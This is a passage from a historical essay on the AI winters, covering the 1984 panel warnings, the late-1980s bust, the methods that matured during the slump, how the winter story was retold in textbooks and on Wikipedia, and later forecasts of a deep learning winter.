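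B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University said that AI had already proved useful, and he predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink and become less fragile without bursting. He worried most about the belief that simple methods would become powerful if people just ran more rules on faster machines. Many builders lacked the skill to find out how an expert's knowledge was organised, and he expected AI to be blamed for their failures. He compared the field with biotechnology, where companies had survived some incredible claims by going back to solid research.

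John McDermott, the last speaker, questioned the panel's assumption that disappointed people would withdraw their money. They might be wrong about what AI systems could do, how much training the builders needed, how many projects would succeed or how often a finished system would make mistakes, but he argued that they would discover the truth and become better-informed customers. His argument depended on enough successes to keep them interested, and someone in the audience asked him to name some apart from his own. He listed several but could not say how much money they saved or how regularly people used them.

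In the transcript that McDermott and colleagues published, a mathematician also said that most high-technology fields go through booms and busts, recalled that a shortage of mathematics PhDs in the early 1960s had become a glut, and advised AI researchers to call themselves computer scientists if necessary. A man from one of America's fifty largest companies said that his group of four was already trying to drop the term "AI" to keep expectations down. Schank replied that he wished he could follow up in two years.

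### The bust

The trouble began with hardware. Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated, which both grew out of MIT, sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp quickly. Sun and Apollo sold cheaper general-purpose workstations to a much larger market. According to Gabriel, several companies had good versions of Lisp for ordinary computers by 1987, so customers no longer needed a special machine. Lisp Machine Incorporated went bankrupt that year. Symbolics would have lost business whether a customer gave up on AI software or moved the same program to a Sun, so this part of the bust does not show that the software had disappointed anyone.

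DARPA retreated from AI in the same year. Jack Schwartz, the new head of its computing office, did not think AI was the next wave in computing, and Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote that he cut its funding "deeply and brutally". At the end of 1987 the agency abandoned the self-driving vehicle. Haigh also attributes the retreat to the Reagan administration's budget cuts and to disappointing results from several of the projects, though speech recognition was going well. DARPA moved its attention to high-performance numerical computing. Some of the work it had funded was still useful. Related vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving cars, and in 1991 the US military used a planning program from the initiative to organise transport for the Gulf War.

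Gabriel dates the winter from 1988, but the market looked mixed at the time. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a review in a trade newsletter, reported that several tool vendors had gone out of business in 1987 and 1988, and that 1989 sales had fallen short of its forecasts. It had predicted 7,000 sales of tools that ran on personal computers and workstations and cost several thousand dollars, but now estimated about 4,500. Yet it put the combined income from these and mainframe tools at about $52 million, up from $34.5 million in 1988. Companies that used expert systems were still expanding, and many now wanted software that ran on the mainframes they already owned.

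Cutter judged the market to be in its best shape in three years and expected 1991 and 1992 to be better still. It described its method as less than scientific, and its readers were managers and developers of expert systems, who would have welcomed the news. It also thought Lucid would clearly survive, but Lucid went bankrupt in 1994. Even so, its estimates suggest that spending was moving from one group of suppliers to another as the specialist firms failed. People at those firms saw a collapse two or three years before many of their customers did.

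Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, after its planned ten years. Its engineers had aimed for a machine that could make 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second. They built working parallel computers but found no commercial market for them, partly because ordinary computers had improved so quickly.

Conference attendance is the clearest sign of decline in the research community. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its low point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. He gives no figures there for how far it fell. The drop probably exaggerates how many researchers left, since the 1984 conference had already become partly a trade show and some of those who stopped coming were probably salespeople and investors. Haigh found no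 sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors moved to other subjects in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for doctoral students and recent graduates.

### The worst case and what happened

Haigh writes that by the end of the 1980s the disaster was unfolding just as Drew McDermott had described it. The individual elements of McDermott's scenario match events less closely than Haigh suggests.

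| Worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because autonomous vehicles fail | DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987 and cut AI work heavily, but the initiative continued until 1993 |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government immediately leaves computing | The project had little commercial effect, but it ran until 1992 and the government then paid for another large computing programme |
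| Every startup fails | Many closed, but the four leading firms that Senator follows all lasted until at least 1998 |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Many large companies cut back while others expanded; Texas Instruments was still a leading name in Lisp workstations in January 1990 |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became scarcer, but DARPA and others went on paying for some of the work |
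| Everybody renames their projects | Many people did, and at least one company had started before the panel met |

McDermott identified the right weak points, and the scenario goes wrong mainly in having every company fail and all the money disappear. Several of the startups survived by changing their business. IntelliCorp moved from expert systems to object-oriented programming, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*. Companies also kept deploying expert systems. A new conference, which began in 1989, accepted only applications already in service. According to Senator, it published 30 papers in its first year and between 16 and 22 a year from 1990 to 1996.

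McDermott's forecast was wrong. He expected neither the worst case nor a milder version, but a milder version came within about four years. He has a reputation for foresight largely because later accounts tend to leave out his doubts that it would happen. His judgement may still have been reasonable, because if he gave the scenario one chance in ten, one outcome isn't enough to show that he should have put the odds higher.

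Ohlander correctly predicted that the shakeout would hit both the computer makers and the expert systems companies, but he was wrong about his own agency. John McDermott's view that disappointed customers would learn and stay fits the third of systems that thrived and the expanding users in the Cutter review, but not the behaviour of investors or DARPA. Chandrasekaran's "dusk" fairly describes what happened in universities but understates what happened to the vendors.

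Schank was right that corporate AI groups would struggle. There is less support for his claim that complaints from company presidents would make DARPA retreat, because accounts of the retreat instead mention budgets, a change of leadership and disappointing projects. The panel shows that insiders could name the dangers in 1984. But it is poor evidence that they could tell a bust was coming, because of the five speakers who gave a view on the field's prospects, only Schank expected serious trouble.

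### What advanced during the slump

Several of the methods that later revived AI matured between 1986 and 1999. One came from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. He wanted a sounder treatment of uncertainty than the certainty factors in systems such as MYCIN, so he used probability theory. Suppose 1 percent of patients have an infection, and a test is positive for 90 percent of infected patients and 5 percent of the others. The probability that a patient with a positive test is infected is (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 15 percent. This result follows from rates that people can measure, so nobody has to adjust a number until the answer looks right.

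Real problems have too many variables for a complete table of probabilities. A table for 30 yes-or-no variables needs more than a billion entries (2³⁰). Pearl's Bayesian networks link each variable only to the few that influence it directly. If each variable has at most three such influences, it needs at most eight numbers, so 240 are enough for all 30. Pearl published the main account of the method in 1988, at the start of the winter. By 1995 the method had a prominent place in Russell and Norvig's textbook, which soon became the standard one.

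Speech recognition improved through a similar move from rules to statistics. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM stopped trying to write rules for language and instead estimated probabilities from large collections of text. Suppose a speaker says "the ship left the" and then a word that could be "port" or "pork". For each word, the system multiplies how well it fits the sound by how often it follows the preceding words. Even if "pork" fits the sound slightly better, the system chooses "port" because it is so much more common after those words. The training text was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case.

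By 1984 the group could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but each sentence took a mainframe a whole night. IBM applied the same approach to translation in the late 1980s, and by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in much of language research. At the end of the 1990s people could buy a program that transcribed continuous speech on a home computer.

Neural networks also returned. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, the practical training method that networks with several layers had lacked. The method measures the error E in the network's answer, then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight w would change E. Each weight becomes w − η(∂E/∂w), where η is a small step size, and the process repeats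 with the next example. Bell Labs used the method to read handwritten digits, at first with training data from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 a manufacturer built the resulting system into commercial cheque-reading machines.

AI capabilities therefore kept advancing during the second winter, though these examples do not prove that the cuts were harmless. Some important steps came before the bust, and much of the money came from companies that did not think of the work as AI. Haigh notes that IBM did not classify Jelinek's project as AI. The advances would not have shown up in a count of AI grants, and a manager who judged the field by the success of expert systems could easily have missed them. Other research did suffer. Gabriel argues that the winter nearly ended work on programming systems like those on Lisp machines, which let people inspect and change a program while it was running.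 He may overstate the damage because his own specialty was among the losses, but a count of surviving methods would leave out any work the cuts prevented.

### South Korea's spring

The slump was not worldwide. Shin (2018), in *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, found that the number of Korean books and articles with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence" grew steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Government and industry paid for research. The count is only a rough measure of AI, since the first two keywords would also pick up neuroscience, but other events also suggest growth. In 1994 Korean researchers hosted a new international conference on neural information processing, with 300 papers and speakers from twenty countries.

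Local conditions explain much of this growth. The government wanted computers throughout the country, but most Koreans could not easily use them without knowing English. Researchers therefore worked on programs to read handwritten Hangul, the Korean alphabet, whose letters combine into characters that often look very similar. Many thought the existing symbolic methods were unsuitable and turned to neural networks. Korea had no large expert systems industry to lose, and its researchers did not depend on DARPA funding.

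The leaders of Korea's first AI association knew about the earlier disappointments in American AI, including the cuts of the 1970s. Several of them had returned to Korea in 1985 after studying or working in the United States. The association's chairman, Kim Jin-Hyung, wrote in its newsletter in May 1986 that he had seen many failures in which people expected too much from too little investment or from immature technology. The association organised lectures and workshops to warn against hype, and its leaders used the story of the American cuts to argue for modest promises while they built up the new field in Korea.

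## 1990s to 2010s: how the story was written down and handed on

The leaders of South Korea's AI association had seen some of the American failures firsthand, but people who entered the field later relied on others' accounts. Those accounts differ on how many winters there were and when they ended, and a popular version of the 1984 warning misattributes it.

### Histories, textbooks and talks

Pamela McCorduck published *Machines Who Think*, the first major history of AI, in 1979. She described a field that had grown enormously since 1956. Many people now place 1979 inside the first AI winter, but her book doesn't mention a winter because nobody used the term yet.

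Daniel Crevier's *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* followed in 1993, in the middle of the second slump. Its chapter titles run from the "golden years" that began in 1956, through "clouds on the AI horizon", to "the roller coaster of the 1980s". Later writers took two of their best-known stories about the 1970s from this book: Moravec's recollection of the $2 million contracts and the account of DARPA cancelling the speech contract in 1974.

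Students were more likely to read Russell and Norvig's textbook. Its second edition (2003) has a section on 1966 to 1973 called "a dose of reality" and reserves the term "AI Winter" for the years soon after 1988, when many companies failed to deliver what they had promised. A student who relied on this chapter would learn about only one winter, in industry. The division hardly changed in later editions. Alex, a reader who posted notes on one of them, lists "Dose of reality (1966 - 73)", then expert systems from 1969 to 1986, then the return of neural networks from 1986 to the present, with no mention of a winter in any of the headings.

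Lecturers compress the history further. Slides credited to Russel (2016), presumably a misspelling of Stuart Russell, fit it onto two pages. They label 1966–74 "AI discovers computational complexity" (the mathematical study of how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger) and 1988–93 "AI Winter". In the University of Basel course *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Helmert (2025) calls the 1980s a gold rush.

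Two later histories by AI researchers differ even more. Nils Nilsson called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and covered the bust that followed in a chapter called "Speed Bumps" (2010). Michael Wooldridge's history (2020) describes a golden age until 1974, followed by the first of at least two AI winters. When Wooldridge said he planned to tell the story of AI through failed ideas, a colleague replied that it was going to be "a bloody long book", according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

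Some writers count the booms instead of the winters. Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) adopts the division used in Japan's AI community, which commonly calls the present boom the third. This division covers the same ups and downs as the two-winter account but makes the recoveries as prominent as the falls.

Senior researchers also pass the story on in person. Gabriel began a keynote talk in November 2024 by advising his listeners, some of them too young to remember the early 1970s, to decide for themselves how far to trust him. He told them that the Lighthill report had set off the first winter and that a second had hit in 1988. After each winter, he said, new people and new "breakthroughs" bring another spring.

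Gabriel's memory of the first winter is more ambiguous than his summary of it. He had a desk at MIT's AI laboratory when the winter arrived, and its director suggested that he follow a new graduate, David Waltz, to the University of Illinois, where Waltz had a job and wanted to build an AI laboratory. Gabriel remembers this as a time of contraction, and at MIT it probably was. But Waltz's hiring by Illinois, which had no AI laboratory, is an example of the growth outside the leading centres that Haigh describes.

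### The 1984 warning, retold

Readers who look up the term online usually find a different account of its origin from the one in the panel transcript. In October 2014, Wikipedia's *AI winter* said that the term first appeared in 1984 as the topic of a public debate. According to the article, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, who had both lived through the 1970s winter, warned the business community that enthusiasm was out of control and that disappointment would follow, and the industry began to collapse three years later. The article described a winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism among AI researchers spreads to the press, sponsors cut funding severely, and serious research ends.

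People were already repeating this account in September 2008, when a blogger posted *What is AI Winter?*, which has much the same wording and adds, "They were right."

Most of these details conflict with the transcript that Drew McDermott and colleagues published in 1985. Minsky was not on the panel. Waldrop mentioned him once, as a fellow guest at a seminar that the writer Isaac Asimov had organised in New York state earlier that week. Minsky may have given a similar warning elsewhere, but not in this discussion. The panel did not introduce the term either, as McDermott said that "some" people already used it.

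Schank was there, and he did say that doomsday was coming. But his audience was mostly researchers, and near the end a man from a large company said he was probably one of the few business people still in the room. Schank also said he was concerned "not that expectations are too high, but that expectations are too low". He meant researchers' expectations of themselves, because he thought they had forgotten they were there to do science.

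Nobody in the transcript calls the 1970s a winter. The speakers and the audience cited machine translation, speech research, biotechnology, the aerospace industry and the glut of mathematicians as precedents. Answering the question about the speech programme, Ohlander added that "the bulk of the AI program stayed intact". His remark suggests that in 1984 people at the agency did not remember the previous decade as a general collapse, although he had the information second-hand and, as a DARPA official, had reason to be reassuring.

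The chain reaction is also missing from the panel discussion. Schank thought the press was irrelevant, and in his version the trouble spread from disappointed companies to the Department of Defense. He believed that too much money for product development was already hurting research, whereas in Wikipedia's version research ends because the money has gone. One audience member suggested that sensational journalism could fuel a cycle of boom and bust, but Waldrop doubted that such coverage would have much effect on serious decision makers. Wikipedia cites page 203 of Crevier's history, written nine years after the panel, for the chain reaction, so it probably comes from Crevier or from an editor's summary of that page.

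The article changed over the following decade, and some of its corrections introduced new mistakes.

| Version of the article | Second winter | Who gave the 1984 warning | Status of the chain reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | 1987–93 | Schank and Minsky | The article's own description of a winter |
| January 2021 | 1987–93 | Schank and Minsky | The article's own description of a winter |
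| February 2024 | 1987–2000 | Schank and Minsky | Something the two speakers described |
| 2026 | 1987–2000 | Schank and John McDermott at the top, Minsky and Schank further down | Something the two speakers described |

Between the second and third versions, Wikipedia editors replaced "It is a chain reaction" with "They described a chain reaction". This attributed the theory to two named people, neither of whom had put it forward at the panel. Someone later replaced Minsky with John McDermott in the opening. John McDermott had spoken at the panel, but he doubted that disappointed people would withdraw their support. The editor may have confused him with Drew McDermott, who introduced the worst case.

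The explanation for winters changed too. In 2014 the Wikipedia article called a winter primarily a collapse in how government bureaucrats and venture capitalists perceived AI, while the technology kept improving. By January 2021 it attributed winters to hype, in the form of developers' promises, users' expectations and media promotion. The older explanation suggests that sponsors misjudged the field, and the newer one that the field caused its own winters. They therefore differ on whether better-informed investors could prevent the next bust.

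Other websites have gone further. *This week in The History of AI* says Minsky and Schank warned of "a second AI winter" in 1984, which would mean that people had already recognized a first one by then.

In the retold version, two eminent researchers predict a bust, explain how it will unfold and are right within three years. This version supports the expectation that AI moves in cycles much better than the transcript does, because it suggests that experts can see a winter coming and know what causes it.

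### When did the second winter end?

Wikipedia moved the end of the second winter from 1993 to 2000, which lengthened it from six years to thirteen. Haigh was still quoting the site's 1993 date in December 2023. In Communications of the ACM, he argues instead for a slump of about two decades, using measures other than conference attendance. By 2010, the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still falling. No one received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work in AI between 1995 and 2010. Judea Pearl received it in 2011.

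Yet researchers kept announcing that the winter was over. The 2014 Wikipedia article collects several examples. In 1988, the year Gabriel says the winter began, Raj Reddy, president of the American AI association, told its members that "the mythical AI winter may have turned into an AI spring". McCorduck later wrote of "shoots of green" in the 1990s, and two researchers declared "Spring is here!" in the association's newsletter in 1999. In 2005, the New York Times reported that researchers were talking of a spring.

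These people were not all measuring the same thing. An end date of 1993 fits the shakeout among expert systems companies and the close of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. Awards and mentions in books reflect prestige, which recovered much later. Neither is a good measure of technical progress, because researchers who worked on neural networks and statistics often called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. Anyone who uses the second winter to estimate how long a bust lasts could therefore answer six years or twenty, depending on which decline they measure.

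### Whose memories the histories record

Haigh's first claim about bias, his worry about who wrote the memoirs, rests on evidence that only a few laboratories controlled the field's public voice. Six of the nine invited papers at the 1977 conference came from Minsky, McCarthy, Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those students. The eight people who wrote the 1970s textbooks all had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and Minsky had directed the doctoral work of three of them.

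Haigh also notes that scientists usually organise histories of their own field around discoveries, but Wooldridge, Nilsson and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden organised their histories of AI around changes in government funding. He thinks AI depended on persuading a few rich sponsors, partly because it needed expensive computers and had little to sell. A researcher whose laboratory had one sponsor would naturally remember the years when that sponsor cut funding.

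Garvey makes a similar complaint, that insiders wrote most of the histories and usually took a narrowly American view. Nilsson, however, does not fit easily into Haigh's account. He worked at the Stanford Research Institute and later at Stanford, two of the best-connected places in the field, yet he remembered the late 1970s as a boom. Working at a leading laboratory evidently did not commit a writer to the winter story. A fairer test would compare the memories of people who worked at large and small laboratories in the same years, which Haigh's columns do not do.

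Haigh makes the second claim in a footnote, where he writes that the idea of a 1970s winter "seems driven more by online summaries than scholarly history" and gives Wikipedia as his example. The second edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook and the 2016 slides support him, since both use "winter" only for the later bust. The transcript also supports him, since nobody in it applies the word to the past.

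But the label began offline. Jim Howe, a former head of Edinburgh's AI department, wrote in an account dated 1994 that the loss of confidence after the Lighthill report lasted a decade, "the so-called 'AI Winter'". Howe revised the text in 2007 and may have added the phrase then. If the 1994 version included it, a British insider was using the label seven years before Wikipedia launched. Gabriel, who was at MIT, also calls the early 1970s a winter, but he did so in 2024 and could have picked up the word anywhere.

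The two claims are compatible if insiders supplied the memories of particular cuts and later writers, many of them online, gave those cuts a shared name and start and end dates. That would explain how local losses at MIT, Stanford and Edinburgh came to be described as a worldwide event lasting from 1974 to 1980. This is a conjecture, but a search for the phrase "first AI winter" in dated books and web pages would be a simple way to check it.

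Haigh is a historian who also has a background in computing. According to *Thomas Haigh*, a biography from ZKM, a German centre for art and media, he studied computer science at Manchester and directs the ACM's history of the Turing Award, so he is close to the organisation whose membership figures he uses. He also learned AI from one of the textbooks he criticises, an updated edition of the one by Patrick Winston of MIT, which did not cover neural networks.

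### Other lessons from the same past

Researchers who worked on neural networks remember different dates for the AI winter. Their worst years ran from about 1969 to the mid-1980s, so their situation improved just before the expert systems market failed. Many also recall a second lean period, when other statistical methods were more popular, that lasted from the mid-1990s until deep learning succeeded around 2012.

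In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran drew on interviews with participants to study how people in the field remembered the first of these periods. In what he calls the official history, Minsky and Papert proved that neural networks could not progress, and researchers sensibly gave them up. Olazaran accepts the proofs but argues that they did not settle the matter. The theorems covered particular kinds of network, and people could read them either as a reason to stop or as a reason to look for a way to train more layers.

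Olazaran argues that the pessimistic reading of *Perceptrons* won because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own laboratories, sponsors and authorities, and needed to justify its position. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, their supporters rewrote the history and blamed the book for an unjust abandonment of the research. Neither side was necessarily dishonest. In a 1988 essay, Papert conceded that there had been some hostility behind the research for *Perceptrons*, but he thought the new movement exaggerated what the book had done.

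Neural network researchers usually draw the lesson that a scientist should persist with an unfashionable method. They persisted and succeeded, but researchers whose methods never came back seldom give keynote talks about the experience. Artificial life, which includes programs that evolve, faded as a movement, although a 1996 textbook had presented it alongside symbolic AI and neural networks as one of the three main approaches to AI. Haigh's column on the years between the booms, also in Communications of the ACM, mentions the textbook.

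Douglas Lenat also persisted. From the mid-1980s, his Cyc project tried to write down everyday knowledge as rules. He estimated that this would take 2,000 person-years, after which the program was supposed to learn the rest by reading. A private company took over the project in 1994 and has built up 30 million rules, but the program never reached the point where it could learn that way. Judging whether persistence is good advice would require counting projects like Cyc as well as deep learning.

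Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding successful actions), drew a third lesson in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years the most effective methods had been general ones that improve as computers get cheaper. In the pattern he described, researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a method based on large-scale search or learning overtakes the program. His examples include chess, Go, computer vision and speech.

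Sutton begins his account of speech recognition with DARPA's programme of the 1970s. The programme is usually described as a failure in the winter story, but he treats it as an early win for statistical methods over hand-built knowledge. This simplifies what happened, because HARPY, the programme's best system, also depended heavily on built-in information.

Of the three lessons, the winter story concerns sponsors, the neural network story concerns the fate of one method, and Sutton's concerns which kinds of method win over decades. Sutton could be right even if investors lost most of their money next year. Someone who accepts his argument would closely watch the price and supply of computing, because a bust that made computing scarce would also slow the methods he favours.

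### How a story becomes a prior

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this availability. In a 1973 study, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place.

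AI's busts are easy to recall because they have a name, dates, people to blame and a memorable quotation. The steady growth of university AI courses in the 1970s has none of these, and few people outside South Korea have heard of the Korean expansion. Researchers trying to remember what usually happens to AI funding will think of the busts first.

Repetition strengthens the effect. A student might meet the two winters in a textbook, a lecture, a keynote and a Wikipedia article in the same year, and feel that four sources have confirmed the pattern. But all four describe the same events, and the lecturer may have taken the dates from Wikipedia.

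The storyteller's standing matters too. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001) that people tend to copy those whom others respect, and often copy more than the skill that earned the respect. AI's founders had plenty of prestige, with four of the first ten Turing Awards. A professor who lost a grant in 1988 knows far more than a student about how a laboratory survives a cut, but may know no more about the field's total funding at the time or the finances of today's companies.

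### Lived and inherited experience

*Depression Babies* (2011), by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel, used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007 to measure how living through bad times affects later financial decisions. People who had experienced low stock market returns during their lives were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. Those who did own shares put a smaller part of their money into them. Malmendier and Nagel compared people of different ages in the same year, after allowing for age, income and wealth. Everyone in a given year could read the same news and the same history of the Great Depression, so the differences point to experience rather than information.

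In Malmendier and Nagel's model, a person aged a gives the return from k years ago a weight proportional to (a − k)^λ, for every k from 1 to a − 1. If λ were 0, all years would count equally. They estimated a value above 1, so recent years count most but distant ones still count. With λ set to 1 for simplicity, a 60-year-old's weights are 59 for last year, 58 for the year before, and so on down to 1, which add up to 1,770. Last year gets 3.3 percent of the weight, and the year when that person was 20 gets 1.1 percent.

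Suppose AI researchers learned about funding in the same way. For a researcher aged 60 in 2026, the years 1987 to 1993 would have about 9 percent of the total weight, and the years 2012 to 2025 about 42 percent. For a 35-year-old, the earlier period would have about half of one percent, all of it from early childhood. On this model, lived experience should make nearly everyone now in the field optimistic. If many of them expect a bust, they must have another reason, which could be the inherited story or current evidence such as share prices.

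Expertise probably doesn't remove the influence of personal experience seen in households. *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (2021), by Malmendier, Nagel and Zhen Yan, examined the committee that sets American interest rates. Members' personal experience of inflation helped to predict their votes and forecasts, even though they all had excellent data.

Neither study shows what effect an inherited memory has. The household model gives no weight to years before a person's birth, and comparing people within the same year removes whatever everyone has learned from books. Experiments on gambling suggest that it could matter whether people learn about a risk from experience or from a description. In a 2004 study, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues told some people the odds of each gamble and let others discover them by drawing samples. Those who had only sampled gave rare outcomes less weight than those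 who had read a description. Most AI researchers know the winters from description, so they may give a bust more weight than they would after decades of ordinary years in the field. But a story without personal losses may be easier to ignore, and a reader can revise it after looking at the budgets.

No one appears to have directly measured any of this among AI researchers. Michael and colleagues' survey of NLP researchers recorded who expected a winter and when respondents had first published, but not where they had learned about earlier winters or whether that history had influenced their answers. Gabriel's talk is an example of someone passing the story on, but it does not show that anyone in the audience changed their mind.

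In a simple experiment, researchers could randomly assign volunteers from AI conferences to read the two-winter account, Haigh's account with the membership figures, or nothing. All of them would then estimate the probability that private AI investment will halve within five years and, separately, the probability that progress on an agreed set of tests will stall. If the two-winter account raised both estimates, it would be affecting beliefs about technology as well as money, although the history behind it is mostly about money.

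## 2008 to 2022: the story used to forecast the end of the deep learning boom

Between 2008 and 2022, a number of researchers and journalists wrote down what the earlier AI winters led them to expect, though almost none gave a date for another winter. Some forecast one, others gave advice on avoiding one, and a few only asked whether one was coming.

### Hendler's conditional warning

In 1999 James Hendler and another researcher announced in the American association's newsletter that spring had come. But in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, a 2008 editorial in IEEE Intelligent Systems, he asked whether AI was headed for another winter and answered, "Not if we take action now."

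Hendler argued from the history of the 1980s winter. According to Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, a guide for researchers who talk to journalists, he traced it to three conditions that came together. The US government had cut AI funding in the 1970s, but researchers felt the effect only five to ten years later, as projects that were already funded ended. AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to topics where they had made less progress. Hardware also became so cheap that the old centres lost their advantage. According to the 2014 version of Wikipedia's article, Hendler warned of a winter in the 2010s because he saw European and American funders moving money from basic research to applications.

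His argument about delayed effects does imply a rough date. If funders changed course around 2008, the damage should have appeared between 2013 and 2018, which were the first years of the deep learning boom. The delay doesn't fit the 1980s very well either. Researchers should have felt a cut made in 1974 by 1984 at the latest, but the expert systems market was still growing then. Cheap hardware ruined the makers of Lisp machines in the 1980s, but in 2012 it helped start a boom. AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in the ImageNet image recognition contest set off that boom, was trained on two graphics cards designed for video games.

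This does not make Hendler's editorial a failed forecast, because he expected a winter only if nobody acted, and it is very hard to know what funders would have done without such warnings.

### Piekniewski's forecast

The closest thing to an outright prediction was *AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018), which Filip Piekniewski, a researcher in computer vision and robotics, posted on his blog on 28 May 2018. He offered three kinds of evidence.

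Piekniewski began with the behaviour of prominent people. Andrew Ng, a champion of deep learning, had posted 0.802 tweets a day in 2016 but only 0.263 in the first months of 2018. Yann LeCun had stopped running Facebook's AI research to become the company's chief AI scientist. Piekniewski thought big companies were slowly losing interest. The tweets are poor evidence even by his own figures, because Ng's rate had also fallen by almost half in 2015 before reaching its highest level in 2016.

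His main technical argument was that neural networks had grown much faster than their abilities. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, the adjustable weights in the network. Piekniewski supposed that some networks were by then at least 1,000 times larger, and he doubted that they were even 100 times as capable. He based this on an OpenAI chart of the computing used to train various systems. On his reading, image recognition had stopped improving at around 100 times AlexNet's computing. The systems that used the most computing played games, where a program can produce its own practice data. He argued that outside games, more computing would achieve little without far more data, which researchers did not have.

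He considered self-driving cars the biggest blow. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Tesla had promised a drive across the United States without human help but had not managed it. Nvidia's test car averaged less than ten miles before the human took over, according to the California records he cited.

Piekniewski compared predicting an AI winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is "almost certain" to come at some point but impossible to time. He was fairly sure that a winter was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later", but had no idea how deep it would be. His post doesn't discuss what happened in the 1970s or 1980s. He took only the name and the belief that booms end from the winter story, and he relied on that belief to conclude from the trouble with self-driving cars that the whole field would collapse.

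Piekniewski complained in *AI winter addendum* (2018), nine days after his original post, that people were quoting him as having said that the hype was fading. He had meant that it was doing very well on the surface but "cracking" underneath. That made the forecast harder to check, because continued enthusiasm was now compatible with it. By October the original post had received nearly a quarter of a million views and coverage in Bloomberg, Forbes and the BBC. Piekniewski took its popularity almost as proof that something was going on behind the scenes. The popularity was good evidence that many people had doubts about AI, but not that those doubts were correct.

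### Warnings from the press and from researchers

Cummins also treated the stalled vehicles as a possible sign of winter in *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, a 2018 article for Popular Science, though she wrote that winters are hard to predict and vary in intensity. Fournier-Viger (2018), in *Is the next artificial intelligence winter coming?*, worried about investors. At a technology fair in China, he had seen many companies showing similar computer vision products. He thought that some investors expected returns that would not arrive in the short term, and that they might invest less if they were disappointed.

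The argument that relied most purely on history appeared that November in Mind Matters (2018), a website sceptical of claims about machine intelligence. The writer stated that roughly every decade since the late 1960s had brought a promising wave of AI, which then failed on real problems and caused research funding to fall. That would make about five crashes, whereas the usual account has two and Haigh accepts only one. The writer asked whether AI was headed for another winter but did not clearly answer.

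Thirteen months later, the writer for Mind Matters (2019) reported that researchers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had admitted that "the end is near". The prediction of an end was the writer's own, as the researchers quoted in support were describing technical limits. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that deep learning had quickly overcome some long-standing challenges but did not seem immediately suited to many others. Yoshua Bengio, one of the method's pioneers, said that machines learned narrowly and needed more data than people do.

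Hao (2019) also used the past to make a forecast. Her MIT Technology Review study of 25 years of research papers, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, suggested that the era of deep learning might come to an end. That could happen without a winter, because one method can replace another without any fall in funding.

On Christmas Day 2019, the AI researcher Eric Jang published quotes from the 1984 panel in *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"*. Jang (2019) introduced the transcript as a discussion of whether the field was approaching an AI winter and remarked that much of it read as if it had been written 35 years later, but he made no forecast. He mainly chose passages on the public's fears about computers, careless corporate AI groups and the neglect of science. He included neither Drew McDermott's worst case nor any of the forecasts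 by Ohlander, the DARPA official. The parts he found familiar mostly concerned the mood of the field, which is of little use for forecasting its funding.

In January 2020 the BBC's *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an 'AI winter'?* quoted several people in the field. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University described "a general feeling of plateau". Gary Marcus of New York University said that people increasingly realised current techniques could take them only so far. Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University liked the term "AI autumn". Neil Lawrence, who had just moved from Amazon to Cambridge, thought the industry was still in its "wonder years". Most of these comments concerned hype and technical progress. The reporter mentioned money mainly as a reason not to use the word "winter", since companies were investing billions.

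Two papers from 2021 contain more academic warnings. The review by Toosi and colleagues has the subtitle "how to prevent another winter". In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell begins with the self-driving cars that companies had promised for 2020, then quotes McDermott's worst case, in which a backlash follows because autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". DARPA did drop a self-driving vehicle in 1987, but a second disappointment with the same application did not mean that the rest of the field was in the same position.

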